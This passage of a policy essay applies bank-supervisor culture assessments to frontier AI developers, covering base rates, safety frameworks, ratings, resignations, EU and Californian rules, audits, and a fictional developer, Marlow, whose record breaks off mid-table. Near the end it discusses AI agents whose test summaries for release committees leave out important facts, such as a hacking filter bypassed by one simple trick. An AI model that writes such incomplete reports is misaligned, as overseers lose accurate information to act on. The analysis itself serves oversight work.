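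The review also finds that the ratings American examiners give after inspections help predict trouble. Its evidence is mixed on the management rating, which comes closest to assessing culture. A study of ratings from 1984 to 2020 found that the management rating predicted later performance and risk. Another found that it was less closely linked to financial distress than the ratings for capital, asset quality, earnings and liquidity. Some older studies found that ratings go out of date quickly, in one case losing much of their accuracy after three months. DNB often leaves years between examinations of the same board, so it would help to know how long its ratings stay accurate.

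These findings support inspection in general, and an American management rating covers much more than boardroom behaviour. Badev and colleagues also explain why the benefits of supervision are hard to measure. The economy also affects whether a bank recovers. Banks that a supervisor leaves alone may change after hearing what happened to others, which spoils the comparison. Supervisors may also skew indicators that depend on their own judgement if their superiors use those indicators to measure success.

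### Why most warnings could be false alarms

Even if culture predicts trouble, most of the banks an assessment flags may be in no danger. Suppose, for illustration, that supervisors assess 1,000 banks, and 30 of them (3%) will fail badly within three years. The assessment flags 21 of those 30 (70%) and 485 of the other 970 (50%). Only about 4% of the 506 flagged banks will then fail badly.

A flagged bank is still more than twice as likely to fail as an unflagged one. Only nine of the 494 unflagged banks will fail, or just under 2%. But a supervisor who told every flagged board that its bank would fail would be wrong 96% of the time.

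The next table shows the effect of flagging fewer sound banks while still catching 21 of the 30 failures.

| Share of sound banks flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged banks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 4% |
| 20% | 194 | 10% |
| 10% | 97 | 18% |
| 5% | about 49 | 30% |

Catching more failures helps much less than reducing false alarms. If the assessment caught all 30 failing banks but still flagged half of the sound ones, only about 6% of the flagged banks would fail. Assessors who want their warnings taken seriously should therefore put more effort into not flagging sound banks.

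DNB found serious problems at more than half of the boards it assessed, so the first row fits it best. But DNB mostly examines institutions it is already worried about, which makes its warnings more likely to be right. If 10% of those institutions were going to fail, the same assessment would be right for 13% of the boards it flagged. Counting scandals as failures would raise the figure further, because scandals are more common than collapses.

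Whether 4% is good enough depends on what the supervisor does next. Holding a few conversations and giving the risk department an earlier role require little effort, and may be worthwhile even if 24 of 25 flagged banks would have been fine without these steps. Forcing out a chief executive on the same evidence would be hard to defend.

The same arithmetic applies to the Bank of England's claim that a bank with a very poor culture score has a 50% higher risk. If we take that claim literally and the average bank has a 3% chance of failing, a bank with a very poor score has a 4.5% chance. Supervisors should still expect more than 95 out of 100 such banks to survive.

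### The study that would test DNB's ratings

In a proper test, researchers from outside DNB would record the colour and date of each rating in its old files, then find out what happened to each institution over the next three and five years. They would decide beforehand what counts as trouble, such as a collapse, a rescue, a loss above a set share of capital, or a large penalty. They should leave out penalties that DNB itself imposed, because supervisors may look harder for violations at an institution they have already rated red.

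The researchers would also have to test whether the ratings added to what DNB already knew. They would compare institutions that had similar capital, profits and ordinary supervisory ratings at the time but different colours for behaviour. If the red institutions did no worse than the green ones, the psychologists' ratings would have given DNB no new information about which institutions were in danger.

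Old files can't show how often DNB would find serious problems at ordinary institutions. DNB could find out by assessing a few chosen at random each year. It could also give a second team the same documents and interview notes, without the first team's conclusions, and compare the two ratings. If the teams often disagreed, the ratings couldn't be very accurate.

The biggest obstacle is the small number of failures. DNB had carried out roughly 100 examinations by mid-2018. If 3% of them were followed by a failure within three years, researchers would have only three failures to study. An assessor who flagged boards by tossing a coin would have a one in eight chance of flagging all three. To get more cases, supervisors in several countries would have to pool their ratings, which would require similar definitions of red, orange and green. With 1,000 ratings and 30 failures, an assessor would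 be much less likely to flag every failure by chance.

Testing whether the examinations make banks safer requires a different design. DNB could take institutions that raise no urgent concern, examine a random half now and the rest in three years, and compare the two groups in the meantime. If directors in the second group heard what DNB had told the first, their institutions might improve too, and the comparison could understate the benefit. DNB would also have to examine an institution in the second group early if a serious concern came up.

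Where an experiment isn't possible, Badev and colleagues recommend contribution analysis. The supervisor sets a specific goal, explains how its work is supposed to achieve that goal, and looks for evidence at each step, including evidence of other causes. For DNB, the goal could be that the risk department comments on every acquisition before the board votes. Researchers could compare board papers from before and after the examination, and check whether a new chief executive or a change in the law explains any difference. They would need only the records of banks DNB has already examined, so DNB could start without waiting for another bank to fail.

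## What is known about decision-making culture at AI developers, and who could examine it

DNB learns most about a board by reconstructing one real decision. At a frontier AI developer, most of the risk to outsiders comes from decisions about whether to train a more capable model, whether to let the company's own staff use it, whether to release it, and whether to delay any of these steps.

Internal use of new models is easy to overlook. Staff may use a model to write code or run experiments for weeks before any customer sees it, so it can do damage inside the company's systems even if it is never sold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI is the only developer that discloses how its external testing relates to internal use. OpenAI indicated that external testers finished only after a period of broad internal use.

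### Who decides at the main developers

Most leading developers explain how they make these decisions in a published safety framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 such frameworks in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The developer tests for these abilities, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels: "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them even during development.

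Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote the rules on who applies these thresholds. At OpenAI, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Leadership makes the decision, and may do so without the group's participation. A board committee can demand information and reverse the decision.

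Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and passed their conclusions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports that explain why it is continuing with development and release. The reports include estimates of the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is roughly what Anthropic adds to the danger that other developers already create. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it depends partly on the marginal estimate.

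| Developer | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Board and Trust must approve in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | Not clearly defined | Unclear whether any body can halt a release against the executives' wishes |
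| Meta | A leadership team | Framework gives the board no power over releases |
| xAI | Not defined | No advisory, audit or oversight body |

Developers have become less willing to commit to a delay. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes an appendix on competitor-related commitments. An outsider can fairly easily check a promise to stop at a certain test result, but a promise to stop unless rivals are being less careful depends on the leaders' opinion of those rivals. It therefore matters more whether anyone involved in the decision can challenge that opinion.

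### A rating of the published frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how developers manage risk. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score runs from 0%, for a subject the framework doesn't mention, to 100%, for a commitment of the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher scored risk governance, another scored everything else, and two more reviewed all the results.

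Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would score 54%. Risk governance had the largest gap between the median (20%) and the score a company could reach this way (75%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because developers could borrow governance practices from older industries but mostly haven't. That seems right, since appointing an internal auditor, for example, doesn't require new scientific research.

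OpenAI scored 35% for governance, but its scores on the separate criteria varied widely.

| Governance criterion | OpenAI | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee on risk | 90% | 90% |
| Board-level risk committee | 90% | 90% |
| Challenge to management's decisions | 50% | 50% |
| External audit | 50% | 90% |
| Speak-up culture | 25% | 90% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 50% |

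A bank supervisor would recognise this pattern. OpenAI has bodies that meet to consider risk, but its framework describes no senior executive whose main job is risk and no internal auditors who check whether the process works. OpenAI scored only 50% for challenge because its leadership can go ahead without the advisory group. No other developer scored higher, and seven of the 12 scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored low for speaking up because its whistleblower policy includes no commitment not to retaliate.

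Three of the 65 criteria fall under risk culture: tone from the top, awareness of risk in daily work, and speaking up. The scores for these are the least convincing. xAI received 50% for tone from the top partly because of the statement in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Anthropic received 50% for risk awareness because it promised regular training in information security, which is useful but has little to do with whether anyone questions a launch.

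SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall and second for governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's scores against its framework.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the Institute averaged the grades.

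The index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, although its text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

Unlike SaferAI's researchers, these experts also considered what companies had done. One indicator is whether employees feel able to report safety problems, judged by leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents. It comes closer than any of SaferAI's criteria to what DNB looks for. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Meta's policy was of reasonable quality, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of it. They also found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records did not match their policies, citing an alleged dismissal at OpenAI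 and complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

The grades partly reflect the Institute's own aims. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and another is whether it answered the Institute's survey. A developer could do neither and still make careful decisions. The Institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or disagreed sharply.

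Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but the ratings are not independent. The Institute assessed safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although its own experts did the grading. Some of the results differ most where the methods do. Meta finished one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking and well behind it in the Institute's. Stelling and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to their own focus on explicit commitments, which favours a company that states precisely what it will do over one that does more than it promises.

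### What the documents leave out

A framework can understate or overstate a developer's precautions, because some developers may take precautions that they don't publish and others may break their promises. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues add that they checked whether a process exists, not how good it is.

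OpenAI's 90% score for its advisory group does not reflect how the group makes decisions. A group that had approved every launch in ten minutes would earn the same score as one that had held up several launches for a month. Credit Suisse also had the right committees, and they did not prevent its risk management failures. An assessor would want to know when OpenAI's group received the test results, whether it has ever opposed a release, and how the leadership responded if it did.

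Neither rating involved interviewing employees or watching a meeting. The Institute sent its survey to the companies themselves, so the survey has the same weakness as a bank's self-assessment. The Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and that, by focusing on practices it can document, it may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

Some developers let outsiders check part of their work. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the chief executive received a report before a launch, but would have to ask the people who wrote it whether they had felt free to recommend delaying the launch.

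### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

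Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied. Speaking for himself, he wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

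In DNB's terms, the belief that stopping would only help a less careful rival is a mindset. The belief may be true, but if everyone at a company holds it, they can use it to justify almost any launch without defending that launch on its merits. It is already policy at companies whose frameworks make a pause depend on competitors. An assessor would try to find out whether the leaders ever test the belief, for instance by asking which rival they had in mind and how far behind it was.

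Hubinger's post is also some evidence of openness at Anthropic, because a senior employee publicly agreed with a critic who had just left. It doesn't show that a junior engineer would feel as free to do so, and senior staff at banks tend to see the culture more favorably than junior staff do.

David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI is more directly about how the company makes decisions. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He repeated on American public radio that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech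 culture*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the main argument of Robinson's essay, that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and improving safeguards in response "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Robinson wrote that these failures are growing in scale as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

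That reply doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Robinson had already granted that OpenAI improves its safeguards after each failure. The pattern he describes resembles what DNB calls single-loop learning, because OpenAI changes its safeguards but keeps its belief in trial and error. OpenAI could fairly say that trial and error works well when failures are small and reversible, and that some faults only appear when many people use a product. The dispute depends on how bad the next failure could be. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that some harms from AI could be too large or too permanent for this to work.

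### How much weight to give people who leave

People who resign in protest are a biased sample of a company's staff. They are more likely than their colleagues to think badly of it, and having given up a well-paid job, they have a reason to believe they were right to leave. The number of such resignations also shows very little about how many employees share their view. Suppose two developers each employ 2,000 people, and 20 employees at one and 1,000 at the other think their company is reckless. If two people resigned from each company and said publicly that it was reckless, the news reports would look much the same.

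The number of public critics also depends on what a company allows. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised not to impose agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, while Meta has enforced an agreement against criticism. Comparing the two by their number of critics would favor the company that made criticism harder. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that no connection with Robinson's departure has been reported, but such dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they say, whether or not the company was justified.

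Still, people who leave know things that no published framework contains, and they no longer have to please their managers. Robinson's account deserves particular attention because he led the writing of safety reports that outsiders depend on. It is also specific enough to check. If launches left too little time for careful work, the company's records should show test results arriving days or hours before a release, or safety staff asking for more time and not getting it.

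DNB would treat one such account as a lead and look for support from other sources. The obvious next step is to interview people who stayed at the company, in confidence and without letting the company choose them. Coxon's and Robinson's statements are also warnings with known dates, and Robinson's has the advantage of predicting that failures will recur and get bigger.

### The risk-culture measure in the EU code

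The European Union has already adopted the language of bank supervision. Developers can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission says this chapter concerns a small number of companies, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed between five and 15.

Measure 8.3 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is titled "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". Companies that sign the code promise to ensure that the people responsible for managing risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The measure gives seven examples of a healthy culture, which the table sets beside the FSB's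 four indicators.

| FSB indicator | Closest example in Measure 8.3 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Leaders clearly explain the safety framework to staff | The FSB also looks at what leaders do |
| Accountability | None | Measure 8.1 assigns responsibilities, but neither measure mentions penalties for ignoring a limit |
| Communication and challenge | Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Little difference |
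| Incentives | Incentives and independence for staff who assess and reduce risk | The FSB covers pay and promotion across the whole firm |

The difference over incentives matters because a developer could protect its safety researchers' pay and still promote its head of research for launching quickly. An assessor using the FSB's indicators would look at both.

The other four examples in the code concern speaking up: anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, people use the internal reporting channels and get a proper response, the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy each year, and it does not retaliate against anyone who reports a risk to the authorities. These examples go further than the FSB's list and suit an industry where several of the best-known warnings have come from employees. But fear can distort both the survey answers and the number of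 reports, as it can at banks.

The seven items in the list are examples joined by "and/or", so a company can keep its promise without meeting all of them. It could satisfy several by sending an email and publishing a web page.

Measure 8.1 is more demanding. Under it, a board committee or independent body oversees risk, and executives are responsible for the risks their work creates. A separate risk executive, who must not also run research or products, monitors the risk management process, and someone supported by an internal audit function checks that it works. This is close to the three lines of defence used by banks. OpenAI's published framework scored 0% on the risk executive and internal audit roles, although the company may have filled them without saying so in the framework.

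### Who has a legal right to look inside

DNB can require a bank to take part in an examination, but the authorities that oversee AI developers have narrower powers, or at least powers designed for other purposes.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Enforcement can include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). None of these would by itself let an official sit in on a meeting where leaders discuss a launch. But under Measure 10.1 of the code, signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and supply this information when the Commission's AI Office requests it. An assessor could start to reconstruct a decision from those records, much as DNB starts with board papers.

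According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the code also expects companies to go ahead with development, release and use only if the risks are acceptable. A request about one launch could therefore cover who judged the risk acceptable and on what evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

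The AI Office would also need people who can interpret the answers. When the code came out in July 2025, the chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit leading technical experts. They didn't mention psychologists or anyone else trained to examine how a group makes decisions. Judging by the size of DNB's team, the AI Office would need only a few such specialists.

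California relies mainly on publication and on employees. Its law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Kodama and Chen 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The penalty for breaking the framework is up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Because the framework is binding, a cautious lawyer also has a reason to word it vaguely.

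Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This gives officials some information about the period before release, but the company writes the summary.

The whistleblower rules may reveal more about culture. SB 53 protects employees in California who assess or manage risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates. Kodama and Chen add that California protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, and that EU law has protected whistleblowers with European contracts since August 2026.

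These rules work better for a definite event, such as a false statement about a test, than for a meeting where everybody stayed silent, because silence is rarely a violation and an employee might not think of it as evidence. A supervisor who regularly interviews employees doesn't have to wait for one of them to decide that a habit is worth reporting.

The federal government has concentrated on the models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Officials who test a model can learn what it can do, but not whether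 someone at the company argued against releasing it or what happened to that person.

Independent auditors may learn more. The Future of Life Institute points to an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires independent audits. How much auditors learn about decision-making will depend on whether they talk to staff or only compare documents with the framework.

A developer's own board may not need a new law to examine how the company makes decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already require reports and information from the company's leaders, so it could commission an examination of how they decided on a particular launch. Outside reviewers can get it wrong, as they did when they cleared ABN AMRO's board. To get a frank answer, a board committee would have to let the assessors choose the launch and the people they interview, and agree beforehand to show the findings to someone outside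 the company.

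## Carrying out such an assessment at an AI developer

Since October 2026, a team from METR has had access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. Outsiders with that access could do much of what DNB's specialists do at a bank, such as reading the records of a decision, interviewing the people who took part and perhaps watching the next one. But METR's expertise is in evaluating AI models, and DNB designed its procedure for companies that take large decisions slowly and have had a supervisor for decades.

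### Proposals for examining developers from the inside

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company, follow the decisions about how it builds and deploys models, and speak directly to employees. Accenture, a large consultancy, will supply some of the evaluators. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's planned tasks are mostly technical, such as testing models and their safeguards. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

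Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The company is right, because an evaluator who depends on a developer's fee has a reason to soften a finding about the person who approves the contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

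OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. A risk culture assessor could also ask who settled the terms and whether anyone at OpenAI compared them with the pledge.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders should start work long before a release. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model, and some of the most severe may arise while staff are using a model internally. Apollo tests AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound whoever does the work. Apollo Research's *Principles for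 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the evaluations may have little effect if developers don't give the findings much weight in their decisions.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes something much closer to bank supervision. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and observe meetings. At first they would mainly spread good practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or revoke a licence.

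Wills accepts that companies paying much higher salaries could win supervisors over, and that hackers could target the secrets supervisors hold. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation would work. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some regulators might have permanent desks in developers' offices. Proposals like these would give assessors the legal power that DNB has, and DNB's method could help supervisors decide what to look for.

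A developer could also begin with its own staff. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends a team that checks the company's risk management and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions such as how much technical information the auditors need and how often they should audit. Internal auditors could easily check whether safety staff received the test results in time for each launch. But Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and the auditors would be under the most pressure when reporting on their own chief executive's behavior.

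The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for outside auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, because a favourable finding about one model can be correct and still mislead people about the company. It defines four levels of audit.

| Level | Duration | What auditors learn about decisions | Rough cost |
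|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Key staff explain who reports to whom | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Decision records, and interviews about how decisions work in practice | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Major decisions as they happen, and safety culture across teams | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Full access for several audit teams, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

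In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Reconstructing a past decision, as DNB does, requires roughly level 2 access, and watching a committee decide requires level 3. But level 3 is difficult mainly for technical reasons, such as keeping track of all the computing power a company uses. Two people can sit in on a meeting without any of that, so the behavioural part of the assessment could start earlier.

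### When to examine, who does it and which decision to choose

DNB has to select institutions by risk, but there are perhaps only five to 15 frontier developers. DNB's team of about ten has averaged at least ten examinations a year, so a team of that size could examine most or all of the developers every year. This would avoid most of the selection bias in DNB's results. The team should also examine a developer after certain events, such as a serious incident, the departure of the head of safety, or a release that the leaders brought forward. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar combination, with periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and extra reviews after major changes.

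Assessors could also copy DNB's thematic reviews, in which DNB looked at one subject, such as decision-making, at several institutions at once. A developer has less reason to feel singled out if it knows its competitors are answering the same questions.

The team still needs psychologists, but they should work with machine-learning engineers. Suppose a committee dismisses a worrying test result in two minutes. A psychologist might take this for deference to the chief executive, while an engineer might know the test has a fault that everyone in the room understood. The engineer can make the opposite mistake by accepting an excuse that is common in the field. Two psychologists, two engineers and someone who has run operations in an industry such as aviation would be enough for one examination. None of them should own shares in a developer or take a job at one for a year or two afterwards. These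 restrictions will make recruitment hard, because few people have the technical skills and developers pay them very well.

The key decision can be whether to start training, allow internal use, release a model or delay any of these. As at a bank, the assessors should choose the decision themselves, and pick one where the developer could realistically have waited. A bank might buy a competitor once in ten years, but a developer may decide on a release every few weeks. Assessors can therefore reconstruct one decision in detail and a dozen others in outline, and count how often an objection changed the outcome. DNB seldom has enough comparable decisions to do this.

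Short release cycles have a drawback too. An examination with 20 or more interviews takes months, and the company may release two more models before it ends. The assessors should therefore look for habits that persist across releases, and leave judging the safety of a particular model to the technical evaluators.

Assessors may find no meeting to reconstruct for the decision to use a model internally, because engineers may have started using it as soon as it worked. If nobody at the company can say who allowed this, that is a finding about accountability.

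### Documents, messages and interviews

At a bank, assessors start with minutes and board papers. Staff at an AI developer are more likely to argue in chat channels and in comments on shared documents. These records are often better evidence than minutes, because people wrote them at the time and probably didn't expect an assessor to read them. There may be too many to read, so the assessors should choose the dates and search terms themselves and search only work accounts. They should also ask for earlier versions of the release report, to see whether anybody softened a warning.

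*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) observes that software tools save version histories automatically, but that teams record changes to their goals in scattered notes, if at all. Assessors may therefore learn exactly when somebody changed a safety filter and still have to ask why. Internal records will also become less informative as assessors use them, because people who know that outsiders read their messages can talk by phone instead.

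Trade secrets affect where the assessors work more than what they can find out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored company devices. To reconstruct a release, assessors need to know when the safety team received its results and who objected to its date, but they rarely need to know how the company trained the model.

AI agents may now have run the tests and written the report for the committee. When people wrote such reports, a clear argument was some evidence that somebody at the company understood the risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes testing whether the decision-makers can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to predict what the system will do, challenge it, and revise it when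 the evidence changes. It also proposes that they write down what they don't understand.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company and devised tests, but nobody has taken them yet. Assessors could still use the idea in interviews by asking each committee member which safeguard was the weakest and what result would have made them postpone the launch, then comparing the answers with the original test logs. They should also find out whether an agent left anything important out of its summary, and who was responsible for noticing the omission.

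DNB's interview questions about "decision-making process X" need little change, but the choice of interviewees should change. Assessors should interview testers, security staff, contractors and some former staff as well as leaders. They also have to allow for employees' commitment to the company's mission. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Such people may object more readily than bankers do. They may also excuse a rushed launch because they believe the world is safer if their company leads, or be less open with an outsider who could slow it down. Assessors should ask about a time when safety conflicted with the launch date, and what the company did.

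### Survey, observation, rating and remedy

A survey should ask about the most recent release. As at banks, it should also record each respondent's team, because safety testers may be a small fraction of the workforce. It should group any team of fewer than about ten people with a similar team to protect anonymity.

Two assessors can watch a release committee much as they would a bank's board. The committee meets often, so they can attend several meetings at short notice, which makes it harder for members to stage a meeting for them. If the company records its video meetings, the assessors can also measure speaking time at a past meeting that nobody expected them to study.

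An assessment at an AI developer can use DNB's three colours, but the criteria have to change. DNB counts major losses towards a red rating. At an AI developer the first major failure might be irreversible, so the assessors should consider how much harm the next decision could do. Red should mean that the company has to change before its next major release, and orange within its next three. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with the conditions under which it stops being valid, and ratings should too. A new chief executive or a much more capable model would be a good reason to reassess.

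Many of DNB's remedies, such as involving risk staff earlier, would also work at an AI developer. But Kroll and colleagues point out that permission to raise a concern doesn't prevent an accident. It matters whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. Large technology companies already do something like this by setting limits on outages in advance. If a service exceeds its limit, new features have to wait. Leaders can usually override the limit, but they have to justify doing so afterwards. A developer could set similar limits for safety test results.

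### A fictional release under competitive pressure

Marlow is a fictional developer with 1,200 employees. Its founder is chief executive and controls most of the votes. Marlow planned to release a new model on 28 May. On 11 May a competitor announced a similar model for 19 May, and Marlow's chief executive moved Marlow's release forward to 18 May. On 14 May the eight members of the release committee approved the new date in an hour. In July the assessors chose this as their key decision, because the safety testers had lost ten days and Marlow could have waited.

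Marlow had recorded the meeting. The chief executive spoke for 27 of the 60 minutes, the head of product for 12, the head of research for nine and the head of safety for five. The other four members shared the remaining seven minutes. The assessors count 11 separate objections that staff had raised in chat messages and comments on the release report in the previous three days. Only three came up at the meeting. The head of research answered one with test data. The chief executive answered the other two by saying that a delay would lose users to a less careful company, and the committee changed nothing.

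One of those two objections concerned a filter meant to stop the model from helping hackers. It had failed in three of 40 trials. The AI agent that summarised the tests correctly wrote that the filter worked in more than 90% of trials. But all three failures involved the same simple trick, which any user could repeat. When interviewed, only two of the eight committee members knew this, and neither had mentioned it on 14 May.

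The evidence so far suggests a domineering founder, but the 22 interviews make this less certain. Seven committee members say the head of safety could have stopped the release. The head of safety agrees that the rules allow it but says nobody would have accepted a veto that week. However, several people mention that the founder promoted an engineer who had delayed a release in February, and the assessors confirm this from the personnel records. This episode would be hard to explain if staff were simply afraid of the founder.

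The assessors then look at the committee's 12 decisions over the past year. The committee made five of them when a competitor was about to launch, and it changed none of those after an objection. It changed four of the other seven, for instance by postponing a feature. If competition made no difference, all four changes would fall among those seven only about 7% of the time. This suggests that the committee responds less to objections under competitive pressure, but 12 decisions are too few to be sure.

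The survey covers four departments, and 277 people reply.

| Team | Replies | "A serious concern from me could delay a release" | Held back a concern in the past six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 34 of 40 | 35% agree | 44% |
| Security | 45 of 60 | 60% agree | 29% |
| Research | 78 of 120 | 77% agree | 15% |
| Product | 120 of 200 | 85% agree | 8% |

Overall, 73% of respondents agree with the statement. A board that saw only this average would probably be pleased, but it would not see that the people who know most about the tests have the least confidence. The low figures for held-back concerns in research and product are harder to interpret, because people there may have had fewer concerns to raise.

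In August two assessors watch the committee discuss an update to the model. This meeting goes much better than the one in May.

| | 14 May (recording) | 20 August (observed) |
|---|---|---|
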